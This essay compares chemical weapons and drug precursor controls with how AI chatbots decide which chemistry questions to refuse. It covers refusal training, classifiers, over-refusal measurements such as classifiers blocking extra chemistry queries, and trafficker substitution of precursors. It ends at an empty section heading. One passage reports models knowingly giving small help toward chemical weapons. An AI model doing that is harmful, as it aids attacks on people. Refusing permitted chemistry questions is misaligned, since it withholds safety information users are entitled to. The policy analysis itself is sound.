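# Deciding which chemistry questions AI should refuse: lessons from chemical weapons and drug precursor controls

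## Chemicals and chemical knowledge with two uses

AI companies train their chatbots to decline some requests, and in chemistry it is hard to decide which. Many of the chemicals used to make weapons and illegal drugs are ordinary industrial goods, and most people who ask about them have lawful reasons. Governments have worked on a similar problem for decades. They cannot ban these chemicals outright, so their treaties and laws separate lawful from unlawful handling, sometimes by naming chemicals and sometimes by the holder's intended use.

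Factories buy some chemicals in bulk that governments also control because they can be used in weapons. People may ask a chatbot harmless-looking questions about such a chemical, such as what it does to the lungs, how to dispose of a leftover drum safely, or where to buy some. If the chatbot refuses the hazard question, a warehouse worker may miss a warning that is printed on the container's label. If it refuses the disposal question, someone may pour the chemical down a drain. The purchasing question usually comes from a business looking for a supplier, but a poisoner would need the same answer. It is an operational request, meaning a request for help making or acquiring a substance, as opposed to describing it or protecting people from it. The developer has to decide in advance how the chatbot will treat all of these questions, usually without knowing who will ask them.

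A chemical and the knowledge about it can both be dual use, meaning they have legitimate and harmful uses. Pseudoephedrine, for example, is an ingredient in common cold medicines and a starting material for methamphetamine. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the United Nations drug treaties, names it in *Report 2024* (2025) among the chemicals that are hard to regulate without affecting lawful markets.

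Pseudoephedrine is also a precursor, a chemical used to make another chemical, here a weapon agent or an illicit drug. The Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the OPCW (the treaty's monitoring body), defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method. A great many everyday chemicals meet that definition. The glossary in INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025) gives a similarly broad definition but notes that the word sometimes refers only to substances on the drug treaty's lists, which then held 51 chemicals.

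### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, aims to eliminate chemical weapons. It binds states, which must apply its prohibitions to people and companies through national law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states. They undertake never to make, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons, and never to help or encourage others to do what the treaty forbids. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), describes a verification system in which states file regular declarations and inspectors visit the declared military and industrial sites to check their accuracy. The OPCW also carries out challenge inspections on request and investigates alleged use, with a network of outside laboratories to analyze samples. The treaty permits chemistry for industrial,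 agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful purposes, and defines a chemical weapon largely by its holder's intent. It also lists chemicals to guide inspections, but according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

The other treaty is the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, which governments adopted in Vienna in December 1988 and which took effect in November 1990. Treaties of 1961 and 1971 already covered the drugs themselves. The 1988 convention introduced provisions against the diversion of precursors, meaning their passage from lawful trade into illegal hands (INCB, 2026). Its preamble states that the "ready availability" of such chemicals has led to an increase in clandestine drug manufacture (United Nations, 1988). Article 12 requires each party to take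 the measures it deems appropriate to prevent diversion of the chemicals listed in two tables. By November 2024, 191 states and the European Union had joined, and six states had not, according to INCB.

The INCB, which monitors this system, has 13 members. According to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), governments nominate ten of them and the World Health Organization three, the UN Economic and Social Council elects them for five years, and they serve independently of governments. But the Board depends heavily on governments for information, and many report late or never. By INCB's count, only 81 parties had submitted their 2023 data by the deadline, and 115 governments had done so four months later.

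The Board's online notification system is a more direct tool, which exporting governments use to warn importing governments of precursor shipments before the goods leave. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, reports that the system monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. In March of that year it helped authorities stop three tons of a precursor of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The Board estimates that this was enough for 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. The case is good evidence that advance notice can stop a large diversion, but it doesn't show how much gets past, because a trafficker who smuggles a chemical, or buys one that is on neither table, may never appear in the system.

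### How a model comes to refuse

A chatbot's language model first learns from an enormous body of text, including a good deal of chemistry. This stage gives the model knowledge but little tendency to withhold it. Refusals come from later training and from separate programs that the developer runs alongside the model.

The later training uses written policies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, and every category has a written specification of which answers are safe. The trainers first give a reasoning model the prompt and the specification, and record its reasoning and answer. Another model, also given the specification, filters out unsafe answers. The trainers then remove the specification and train the model to produce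 the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives a score for each. The score is

r = h × s

where s runs from 0 for a severe breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and h, also between 0 and 1, measures how helpful the answer is. Because the two multiply, a helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy earns nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the policy forbids detailed advice on buying the chemical from the opening example. Such advice might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a total of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a total of 0.2. An answer that explains that the chemical is controlled and points to the licensing authority might score 0.6 and 1, for 0.6, and training would push the model toward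 that.

Anthropic also uses a document of written principles to train its Claude models. In its "Constitutional AI" method, the model criticizes and revises its own answers using these principles, so the company need not rely on human feedback alone (Fortune, 2026).

All this training produces a refusal boundary, the line between requests an AI model answers and those it declines, in whole or in part. OpenAI trained its earlier models to draw this line simply, by judging the user's intent from the prompt and then either complying fully or refusing outright. Yuan and colleagues argue that this works for openly malicious requests but suits dual-use ones badly. The purchasing question shows why, since it reads the same whoever types it. They tested this on two models that differed only in this part of their training, and also on two released products, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts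 from ChatGPT's users. Models trained to keep the answer within policy, whatever the user's apparent intent, gave safer responses to dual-use prompts and were more helpful. OpenAI ran this test on its own models against its own policies. The paper's detailed case study also concerns biology, so the result applies to chemistry only by analogy.

Training alone does not always stop a model from giving harmful help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that two of its models knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in some settings where they operated a computer. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that label requests or answers so developers can block, limit or review some of them.

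A classifier can also start from a written text. The text for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, includes a list of harmful activities, one of which is "Acquiring precursors or circumventing chemical controls." The purchasing question comes close to that entry, while the hazard and disposal questions about the same chemical do not. The entry names no substance, so the classifier has to determine which chemicals count as precursors and which purchases are suspect.

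Any of these safeguards can cause over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests that are safe to answer. Chemistry seems especially prone to it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of an early Anthropic system that screened both requests and answers, using chemistry questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of queries that the model had not refused. The paper calls the effect relatively modest but more noticeable in chemistry than elsewhere. The system is nearly two years old, so the result is better evidence of where over-refusal is most common than of how common it is now.

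Models from different developers also differ in which subjects they refuse most. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's models of the time gave more flat refusals on chemical risks, while Claude Opus 4 refused far more on biology, a difference the paper attributes to Anthropic's classifiers. A user cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a classifier.

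Researchers measure over-refusal by asking models safe questions that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from a test named OR-Bench and 214 from another, XSTest, and counts evasive answers as well as explicit refusals. Because a model that never refuses anything would do well on such tests, *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, also checks whether models refuse controlled or dangerous targets. It combines the scores for benign and dangerous targets with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the dangerous targets and zero on the benign ones, so its combined score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The benchmark also has a separate category for answers that reveal relevant chemistry before refusing.

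The reason to refuse a chemistry question is uplift, which is how much an AI answer increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it. An answer that repeats a hazard label adds next to nothing, however toxic the chemical, because the person could read the label without AI. For dangerous biological information, Yuan and colleagues link uplift to how detailed an answer is and how easily someone could act on it. If the same holds in chemistry, the name of the substance is a poor measure of uplift.

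### Lists, purposes and what each costs

Governments restrict chemicals in two basic ways, by listing specific substances or by judging what a substance is for. A chatbot that refused by list alone would treat questions about a chemical's hazards, disposal and purchase identically, because all of them name the same chemical. A chatbot that judged by purpose would answer the questions about hazards and disposal, but it could not tell why someone wanted to buy the chemical.

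Lawyers call a more general form of this choice "rules versus standards." A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterward what speed was unreasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to write, since lawmakers have to work out the details beforehand. Standards tend to cost more later, both for people who must work out what the law demands and for courts that apply it to past conduct.

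Whether a rule is worth writing depends a good deal on how often it is used. If writing the rule has an extra cost of F, and the rule saves c each time someone follows or applies it, then it produces a net saving after n uses if n × c is greater than F. A list of chemicals is worth writing for customs officers who check thousands of shipments a year, but assessing and listing a chemical that turns up in one case a decade may never be worth the effort.

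Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A chemical supplier can look up a name in a list in a minute, but may have to investigate to find out what a customer wants the chemical for, and some suppliers will guess instead. However, rules this clear tend to cover both too much and too little. A list burdens every honest buyer of a listed chemical and does not restrict an unlisted one that would serve a criminal equally well.

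Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A list of ten chemicals and a list of ten thousand are both rules. A purpose standard can be a single sentence or come with pages of guidance on what counts as a peaceful use. The more of that guidance officials settle in advance, the closer the standard comes to a rule.

AI refusals fit this scheme only in part. The large number of requests to a popular chatbot is a weaker reason to prefer rules than it seems, because the model processes every request anyway and can judge each one with far less work than a court could. But the model lacks the evidence a court has. A model that applies a purpose standard has to decide before anyone has done anything, often from only a few lines of text, whereas a court judges something a person has already done and can hear witnesses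 about why.

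## Control by purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by listing chemicals. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard rather than a rule. Governments have applied the criterion since 1997, including to attacks its drafters did not foresee.

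### The wording of Article II

The definition in the OPCW's text of Article II covers toxic chemicals and their precursors; munitions and devices specifically designed to kill or injure by releasing those chemicals; and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. These count as chemical weapons "together or separately," so a state cannot avoid the ban by storing its shells apart from the chemicals that fill them.

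A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Because the test is what a chemical can do, many medicines and cleaning products meet it at a high enough dose, whatever their makers intend. Harm from heat or force does not count, so an ordinary firebomb is not a chemical weapon. The definition applies wherever the chemical comes from and however it is made. It does not cover harm to plants, but according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a herbicide could become a chemical weapon if someone deliberately used it to harm humans or animals.

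The definition of a precursor is just as broad, and together the two would outlaw much of the chemical industry if Article II had no exceptions. It allows four kinds of purpose:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fueling a rocket
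- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes"

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a disarmament blog, points out that the treaty therefore prohibits by default instead of listing forbidden purposes. Poisoning a political opponent, for example, is prohibited because it falls under none of the four exceptions. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, protects honest users by explicitly giving each state the right to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

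A chatbot that copied this default literally would over-refuse badly, since most people who ask about a toxic chemical give no reason at all.

### Types and quantities

A chemical intended for a permitted purpose is lawful only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes," a condition that the OPCW calls the "Principle of Consistency." Without this condition, a government could stockpile nerve agent and claim it was for research, and others would have to prove that it wasn't.

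Inspectors can check the condition by measuring quantities. Suppose, with invented figures, that an institute declares that it uses two kilograms of a toxic chemical a year to test gas detectors, and inspectors find 500 kilograms in its store, a 250-year supply. The stock is out of proportion to the stated purpose, so the exception no longer covers it, and the inspectors do not have to establish what the director intended.

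A chemical can also fail the test because of its type. A police force cannot justify keeping a lethal agent for crowd control, even in a small quantity.

Article II applies similar reasoning to factories. A chemical weapons production facility includes any plant designed or used since 1946 to make the most tightly controlled listed chemicals. It also includes a plant for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use in that country above one tonne a year. A plant can therefore fall under the definition even if its product is not on any list. Inspectors have to check whether the country has any lawful use for more than a tonne of the product a year, which they can do without guessing at anyone's motives.

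The test works best on stocks large enough for an army, of chemicals that have only a small market. It is weaker when lawful trade in a chemical is enormous, because the amount needed for an attack is a tiny fraction of that trade. It is also weaker when a very small amount can kill one person, because a laboratory with a plausible research program may hold that much without its stock looking excessive.

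A request to a chatbot has no physical quantity, but a developer can compare its type and level of detail with the purpose the user gives. For example, a teacher preparing a lesson on the history of the treaty does not need a supplier's name.

### The job of the lists

The treaty also has three schedules, which list the chemicals and defined groups of chemicals subject to set controls. They rank chemicals broadly by how dangerous they are and how widely they are used lawfully. The schedules do not define chemical weapons, so a chemical's absence from them does not make it lawful to use as a weapon.

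Article VI requires each state to ensure that all toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes, whether or not they are listed. International inspectors concentrate on the listed chemicals and on certain other plants. In 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 facilities. The other 130, nearly two-thirds of the total, were at "other chemical production facilities," which the schedules alone would not have picked out. These plants make unlisted organic chemicals in amounts large enough to require reporting.

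A chemical that is not on the Convention's schedules can still be restricted, though people tend to assume it isn't. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasize the schedules over purpose, and this has influenced some of its positions on particular attacks.

### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, but The Trench reports that nobody negotiating the treaty in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed it would be a weapon of choice again. The world also produces and consumes more than 55 million metric tons of it a year, far too much for inspectors to track.

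Attackers used chlorine again in Syria. While the OPCW was investigating an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, people repeatedly asked whether chlorine was a chemical weapon. Under Article II, it is one whenever somebody releases it to hurt people, but not when a water company uses it to disinfect a reservoir.

In January 2026, the OPCW published its findings on another of the Syrian chlorine attacks, at Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016. Its investigators had worked on this one attack from March 2024 to December 2025. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow pressurized cylinder, which struck a cave system. According to the OPCW, the attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more. Purpose was probably the easiest part of the case, since dropping a gas cylinder from a helicopter onto a cave has no industrial use. It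 was harder to establish, more than seven years later, what had happened and whose helicopter it was.

A treaty that worked only by list would have had to either include chlorine, which would have made inspectors watch a vast ordinary trade, or leave it out, which would have made the attacks lawful under the treaty. But the purpose criterion did not help anyone foresee the attacks either. A cylinder used in an attack might have looked like any other industrial supply when it was in a depot the day before.

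### The Salisbury nerve agent

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman with no connection to the Skripals, died that summer after handling a perfume bottle that the attackers threw away. Rampling, Britain's representative at the OPCW, said in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that an independent inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death. Russia denies involvement.

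No Novichok was on any schedule at the time of the attack in 2018. Member states added these agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, more than a year later. The poisoning was still illegal when it happened, because a Novichok is a toxic chemical and attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. The listing added declaration and inspection requirements for chemicals that the treaty already banned as weapons.

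The small amount involved was no defense, since Article II sets no minimum. Governments made this point after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was also poisoned with a Novichok in August 2020. According to Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, many delegations at the OPCW's 2021 meetings affirmed that an attack on one individual counts as the use of chemical weapons. By November, 55 states had joined a statement supporting that position. Russia denied responsibility and disputed that anyone had used a Novichok on its territory.

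Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body showed poisoning with a lethal toxin, this time one that occurs in nature. They wrote to the OPCW's director-general on February 14, 2026. He replied on March 2 that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity makes it a chemical weapon, and that it is "irrelevant" whether the chemical came from an organism or a laboratory (OPCW). He settled the legal category using only the text of Article II, but did not settle who was responsible, which the definition cannot determine.

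### Law enforcement and the Moscow theater siege

The Russian authorities had a permitted purpose for using a chemical in Moscow in October 2002, which nobody could claim for the attacks in Kafr Zeita and Salisbury. Armed Chechen separatists were holding about 900 hostages in a theater, and Russian special forces released a secret incapacitating chemical before storming the building. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, report that outsiders believe it consisted of fentanyl derivatives. The troops shot all the separatists and freed most of the hostages, but the chemical killed more than 120 hostages and left many others with lasting health problems.

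Rescuing hostages is law enforcement, one of the four permitted purposes. The word "including" partly determines whether that exception covers a chemical like this one. Article II permits law enforcement "including" riot control, so it must also permit some other kind of law enforcement, and perhaps chemicals other than riot control agents.

The treaty is fairly clear about riot control. It defines a riot control agent as a chemical, not listed in the treaty's schedules, that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, but Article I forbids using them as a method of warfare, so whether a use of tear gas is lawful depends on its purpose. OPCW teams have confirmed that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas, and each side has accused the other of using chemical weapons there.

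States disagreed over whether police could use anything stronger. Germany and Switzerland declared in 2013 that their laws allowed only riot control agents for law enforcement. Russia argued in 2018 that the convention did not regulate police use of aerosols that act on the central nervous system. That position is hard to reconcile with the convention's text. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical and therefore subject to the general purpose criterion. If the criterion applies to tear gas, it is hard to see why it would not apply to a chemical that can make a whole theater audience unconscious.

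Switzerland first raised the matter officially in 2008, and Australia and the United States later joined it. In December 2021 the OPCW's members adopted a decision, sponsored by 52 states, that using these chemicals as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes." The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) gives reasons that draw on its scientific advisers. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and police need it to work fast, so the margin between a dose that incapacitates and a dose that kills can be very small, even for drugs considered safe under controlled medical conditions. The decision also recalls that the types and quantities of a chemical must be consistent with law enforcement, a test that limits the use of chemicals even for that lawful purpose.

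Ten states, including Russia, China and Iran, voted against the decision, and 85 voted for it. Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), written before the vote, makes a fairly complete case against controlling chemicals by purpose. Russia objected that the proposal did not list the chemicals concerned or define "law enforcement purposes," a term that each state interprets under its own laws. It argued that states would therefore apply the ban differently and could easily accuse one another of breaking it. Russia also argued that the proposal created new obligations, for which the treaty requires a formal amendment, and could harm medicine and industry, since many useful drugs act on the nervous system and doctors give some of them as aerosols.

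The medical objection is weak because the decision leaves all other permitted purposes alone, including an anesthetist's work. It is less clear whether the decision created a new obligation. Crowley and Dando regard it as a clarification of existing prohibitions, while China, Iran, Russia and Syria declared that the OPCW had exceeded its powers and that the decision had no legal effect. Fewer than half of the 193 members voted for it, which makes it harder to present as an understanding of the treaty that all members share.

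Russia had a point about the missing definitions. Crowley and Dando support the decision, but they too observe that it doesn't define the class of chemicals it covers. They add that it applies only to that class and to one way of releasing it. They recommend an indicative list of chemicals and chemical families. Such a list would make the standard more like a rule but wouldn't replace it, because an unlisted chemical would still have to pass the purpose test.

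### Weighing the purpose rule

The main advantage of control by purpose is that the drafters did not have to predict which chemicals would be used as weapons. The definition covered chlorine, whose return they did not expect, and Novichok agents, which were not on their lists. Control by purpose also avoids restricting honest users merely because criminals want the same goods. A list with the same coverage would have to include a large share of the world's industrial chemicals and would need continual additions.

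Purpose is hard to prove, particularly before anyone has used the chemical. In August 2025, for example, chemical weapons experts from Syria's fallen Assad government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW thought the cylinders might qualify as chemical weapons and asked the new authorities to keep them where they were. When its team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials reported that someone had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had apparently destroyed them. The authorities have opened an investigation.

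Defenders of the criterion can reply that the types-and-quantities test exists for this reason, and that the holder has to fit an exception. The test works well for a chemical company that keeps records and admits inspectors, who can compare its stock with its business, but poorly for a government that hides its stock. Of 26 problems the OPCW has identified in Syria's declarations since 2014, 19 are still unresolved. A list would not have solved them either, since a state that conceals unlisted chemicals can conceal listed ones too.

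A second weakness is that people can stretch the exceptions. Crowley and Dando warn that a state could use a police program as cover for developing weapons, and that chemicals a government first gives to its anti-terrorist units could spread to the rest of its forces. Several of the states concerned reject the 2021 decision, so the US State Department's claim, quoted in Lokmat Times, that it means countries "cannot hide" such work behind law enforcement is too strong. The decision shows that members can narrow an exception without rewriting the treaty, but they took 19 years after the siege to do so. An AI company can revise its policy much faster, but it would face the same kind of pressure on any broad exception, such as one for "research," because users would soon learn to invoke it.

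The last objection is that the definition depends on national law for its enforcement against individuals. A prosecutor can charge a poisoner only under a national criminal law, which Article VII requires every member to adopt, according to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*. India's law, published by Indian Kanoon, copies the purpose exception and the types-and-quantities test almost word for word, so Indian courts can apply the full breadth of the definition. In a country that has no such law, or is unwilling to apply it, the definition has little force against an individual.

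The OPCW can make up for only part of this. Its director-general told members in March 2026 that he had no authority to act on his own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. The OPCW's standing mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria, and members must decide case by case for any other country. Members can also formally question one another under Article IX, which requires an answer within ten days. In October 2021, Britain used it on behalf of 45 states to ask Russia about the first Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with questions of its own, and according to Jakob each side found the other's answers insufficient. Meanwhile, the European Union, Britain and the United States had imposed sanctions on Russian officials under their own laws.

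Dependence on national law is a weakness of both control by purpose and control by list, because customs officers and prosecutors need national legislation to enforce either one.

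## Control by list: schedules, precursor tables and substitution

A customs officer can identify a chemical and look it up on a list without knowing what the importer intends. This makes a list far easier to enforce than a purpose test, but traffickers can read the same list and use a chemical that is not on it. They have done this repeatedly in the European Union since about 2010, and several governments have responded by listing whole groups of related chemicals.

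### Criteria for the weapons schedules

According to the OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, the treaty assigns chemicals to its three schedules based on their past use as weapons, the danger they pose and the volume of lawful trade in them.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use. A chemical is a candidate if someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It is also a candidate if it poses a high risk for another reason, such as extreme toxicity, a role in the last stage of making a Schedule 1 agent, or a structure so close to a listed agent's that chemists would expect similar effects. Member states can therefore list a chemical that nobody has yet used as a weapon.

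Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and are not made by industry in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or pose a risk in other ways, but that industry may make in large quantities. A chemical with a long record as a weapon can be in Schedule 3 because stricter controls would burden many lawful users.

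The treaty requires members only to take the criteria into account, so the criteria guide the decision but do not settle it. Chlorine appears to fit Schedule 3 well, because it has been used as a weapon and has an enormous lawful market, but it is on no schedule. In Kaplow's terms, members apply a standard once, when they write the list, so that inspectors can apply a rule afterward.

An AI developer could use the schedules as a rough ranking of danger, but not as a list of forbidden subjects. The OPCW notes that scheduled chemicals, including those in Schedules 1 and 2, can have important scientific and economic uses.

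### Drug precursor tables and EU categories

The 1988 drug convention requires evidence that people use a chemical to make illicit drugs before governments can add it to either of the two tables, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanied a proposal to rewrite the EU's precursor rules. This test is narrower than the one for weapons, where expected danger can be enough. If officials apply it strictly, they can list a chemical only after traffickers start using it.

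The EU applies the convention through two regulations, one for trade among its members and one for trade with other countries. They sort chemicals into categories by their role in drug production and the size of the lawful market. The strictest category includes designer precursors, which are close chemical relatives of controlled drug precursors, made to fall outside the list. They have no known legitimate use except research.

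| EU category | Chemicals covered | Main permission needed | Companies holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals that form the core of a drug molecule, including designer precursors | License, with secured premises | 1,201 |
| 2A | Less critical chemicals with a higher risk of diversion | Registration | 689 |
| 2B | Other less critical chemicals | Registration | 1,696 |
| 3 | Bulk chemicals with widespread lawful uses | Registration, for exports above a yearly amount | 726 |
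| 4 | Medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, in trade outside the EU | No license or registration | None |

Depending on the category, companies must also label the goods, keep records for three years, name a responsible officer, report suspicious orders, get permission for imports and exports, and sell only to customers who are themselves licensed or registered. The largest recurring cost is for signed paper declarations in which customers state what a chemical is for. The European Commission estimates that companies spend €22.5 million a year on these declarations. They add a small purpose test to the EU's lists, but the test relies on the customer's word, and the declarations are easy to falsify.

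### Adding a chemical

The latest large addition to the UN tables took about eight and a half months from the vote to taking effect, not counting the time the INCB needed to gather evidence and prepare its recommendation. The INCB recommended 18 chemicals to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body in which governments vote on the tables, and the governments voted to add them on March 19, 2024. The UN secretary-general then notified all governments, and the listing took effect on December 3, 180 days after that notice (INCB).

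The EU has its own procedure in law, so it can list a chemical before the UN does. The European Commission drafts an amendment, publishes it for comment and notifies trading partners. It can then adopt the amendment itself, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object. The procedure takes 10 to 17 months, according to annexes to the Commission's report. The Commission wants to cut the time between first detection and adoption from 14 months to 10.

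Those figures probably make the system look faster than it has been. The same annexes describe a designer precursor that circulated for seven years before the EU listed it, so officials can take a long time to start the procedure.

An AI company can add a chemical to its policy without consulting 27 governments, but it first has to learn that the chemical matters, and it would often learn this from the same seizure reports that governments wait for.

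### What a list makes easy

Most chemical companies identify their products by registry number, a unique code that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each substance. When the EU lists a new chemical with its number, companies estimate that they need one or two hours to check whether they sell it. Without the number, they estimate 7 to 12 hours, because a chemist has to do the work by hand (European Commission).

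A list also lets governments that have never dealt with each other follow the same procedure. More than 190 countries and territories took part in the INCB's advance-notice system in 2025, according to Channel Africa. The INCB runs a similar voluntary system for unlisted chemicals. In its report for 2024, the INCB counted 42 governments that used the voluntary system, compared with 145 countries that regularly used the one for listed chemicals.

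The fentanyl precursor shipment that authorities stopped in March 2025 illustrates what listing a chemical can add. According to United Nations in Ukraine, the chemical had come under international control only three months earlier. The voluntary system might have caught the shipment anyway, but this was less likely because it had fewer than a third as many users.

Because every government reports on the same chemicals, officials can also compare quantities. Governments send the INCB estimates of their annual need for certain stimulant precursors, so an exporter's government can notice an order that is too large for the destination. This check resembles the types-and-quantities test in the weapons treaty, but it depends on good figures, and some of the estimates are more than ten years old. The INCB also suspects that two consignments of 500 kilograms each, one of ephedrine and one of pseudoephedrine,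 were diverted even after the exporting country had given proper notice.

Lists seem to work best when criminals depend on lawful supply. Channel Africa reports that the INCB calls the diversion of legally made narcotic drugs "very low" and says the diversion of psychotropic drugs has "virtually stopped." Those statements concern finished drugs, whose main lawful customers are doctors and pharmacies. The market for precursors is far larger and more varied. Companies in the EU lawfully use 10.6 million tonnes of listed precursors a year, while the incidents member states reported in 2023 involved about 541 tonnes of precursors of all kinds.

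Even a list can leave it unclear what is controlled. EU governments disagree over which mixtures containing a listed chemical remain under control, and one company needed a registration in one country but not in another for the same business. Customs codes also take time to update after a chemical is listed. The INCB has asked for a separate code for each of the 18 chemicals that governments added in 2024, but the next edition of the international code book is not due until 2028.

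New designer precursors are the hardest to check automatically. Many have no registry number, standard name or customs code of their own. Police and customs officers carry handheld scanners that compare a sample with a library of known chemicals, but the library may not include a substance that no laboratory has recorded.

An AI developer would gain some of the same certainty from a list. A reviewer could check whether a model had refused to help a user obtain a listed chemical, whereas two reviewers might disagree about the user's purpose. The developer would also face the same problem with chemicals that have no settled name.

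### Replacement after replacement

EU records show that traffickers have responded to the listing of amphetamine precursors by switching to replacements. The main precursor has been in Category 1 since the 1990s. Traffickers turned to a first replacement, and seizures of it dropped sharply after the EU listed it in late 2013. By 2018 they were using a second. They expected the EU to list that one too, and had moved on to a third by the time it did so in 2020. According to the European Commission, seizures of the second and third then fell, while traffickers were already preparing the next set of replacements.

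Annual seizure totals follow the same cycle. EU authorities seized 53.4 tonnes of designer precursors in 2013, 11.7 tonnes in 2014 and 7.2 tonnes in 2015. Seizures rose to 70.3 tonnes in 2018, fell to 16.6 tonnes in 2021 after the 2020 listings, and reached 131.1 tonnes in 2023, the highest in the series.

About 90% of the key precursors that EU authorities seized in 2023 were designer precursors. The text of the Commission's report gives a total of 142.5 tonnes, but the figures in its chart add up to 145.3 tonnes, a difference that hardly changes the share. The EU had listed many designer precursors by then, so the share of seized chemicals that were unlisted may have been lower than 90%.

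Seizures of a designer precursor fall sharply after the EU lists it. The annexes to the European Commission's report cover nine that the EU listed between 2013 and 2022. The number of seizures fell by about 47% over the one to three years after listing, and the volume seized fell to 9% of its earlier level after three years. Authorities seized 57,000 kilograms of one chemical before its listing and 62 kilograms in the three years after.

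Seizures are an imperfect measure because they depend on how hard officers look. But listing a chemical gives officers more power to seize it, so seizures would probably have risen if traffickers had ignored the listing. The fall is therefore fairly good evidence that traffickers stopped using the listed chemical, but poor evidence that they made fewer drugs. The EU is also likely to list a chemical when seizures are unusually high, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

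Not every listing worked as well. Customs officers still seize the first replacement more than a decade after its listing. Two of the chemicals from 2020 remained widely available, which the Commission attributes to the lack of an international listing. If a chemical is illegal to trade in one region and unregulated elsewhere, a producer outside the region has little reason to stop making it.

The INCB sees a similar pattern worldwide. Governments used its incident-reporting system to share information on more than 500 incidents in the year to November 2024. These involved 147 chemicals, of which 18, or about 12%, were under international control (INCB). The 12% is a share of the chemicals reported, not of their tonnage, so a chemical that appeared once has the same weight as one that appeared a hundred times. It indicates how many alternatives traffickers have, but doesn't measure how much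 of the trade is in unlisted chemicals.

A chatbot that refused only requests about chemicals in the UN tables would have had no rule for the other 129. Some of those have large legal markets, so adding them all to the list would have made the chatbot refuse many legitimate requests.

### Why speed alone does not solve it

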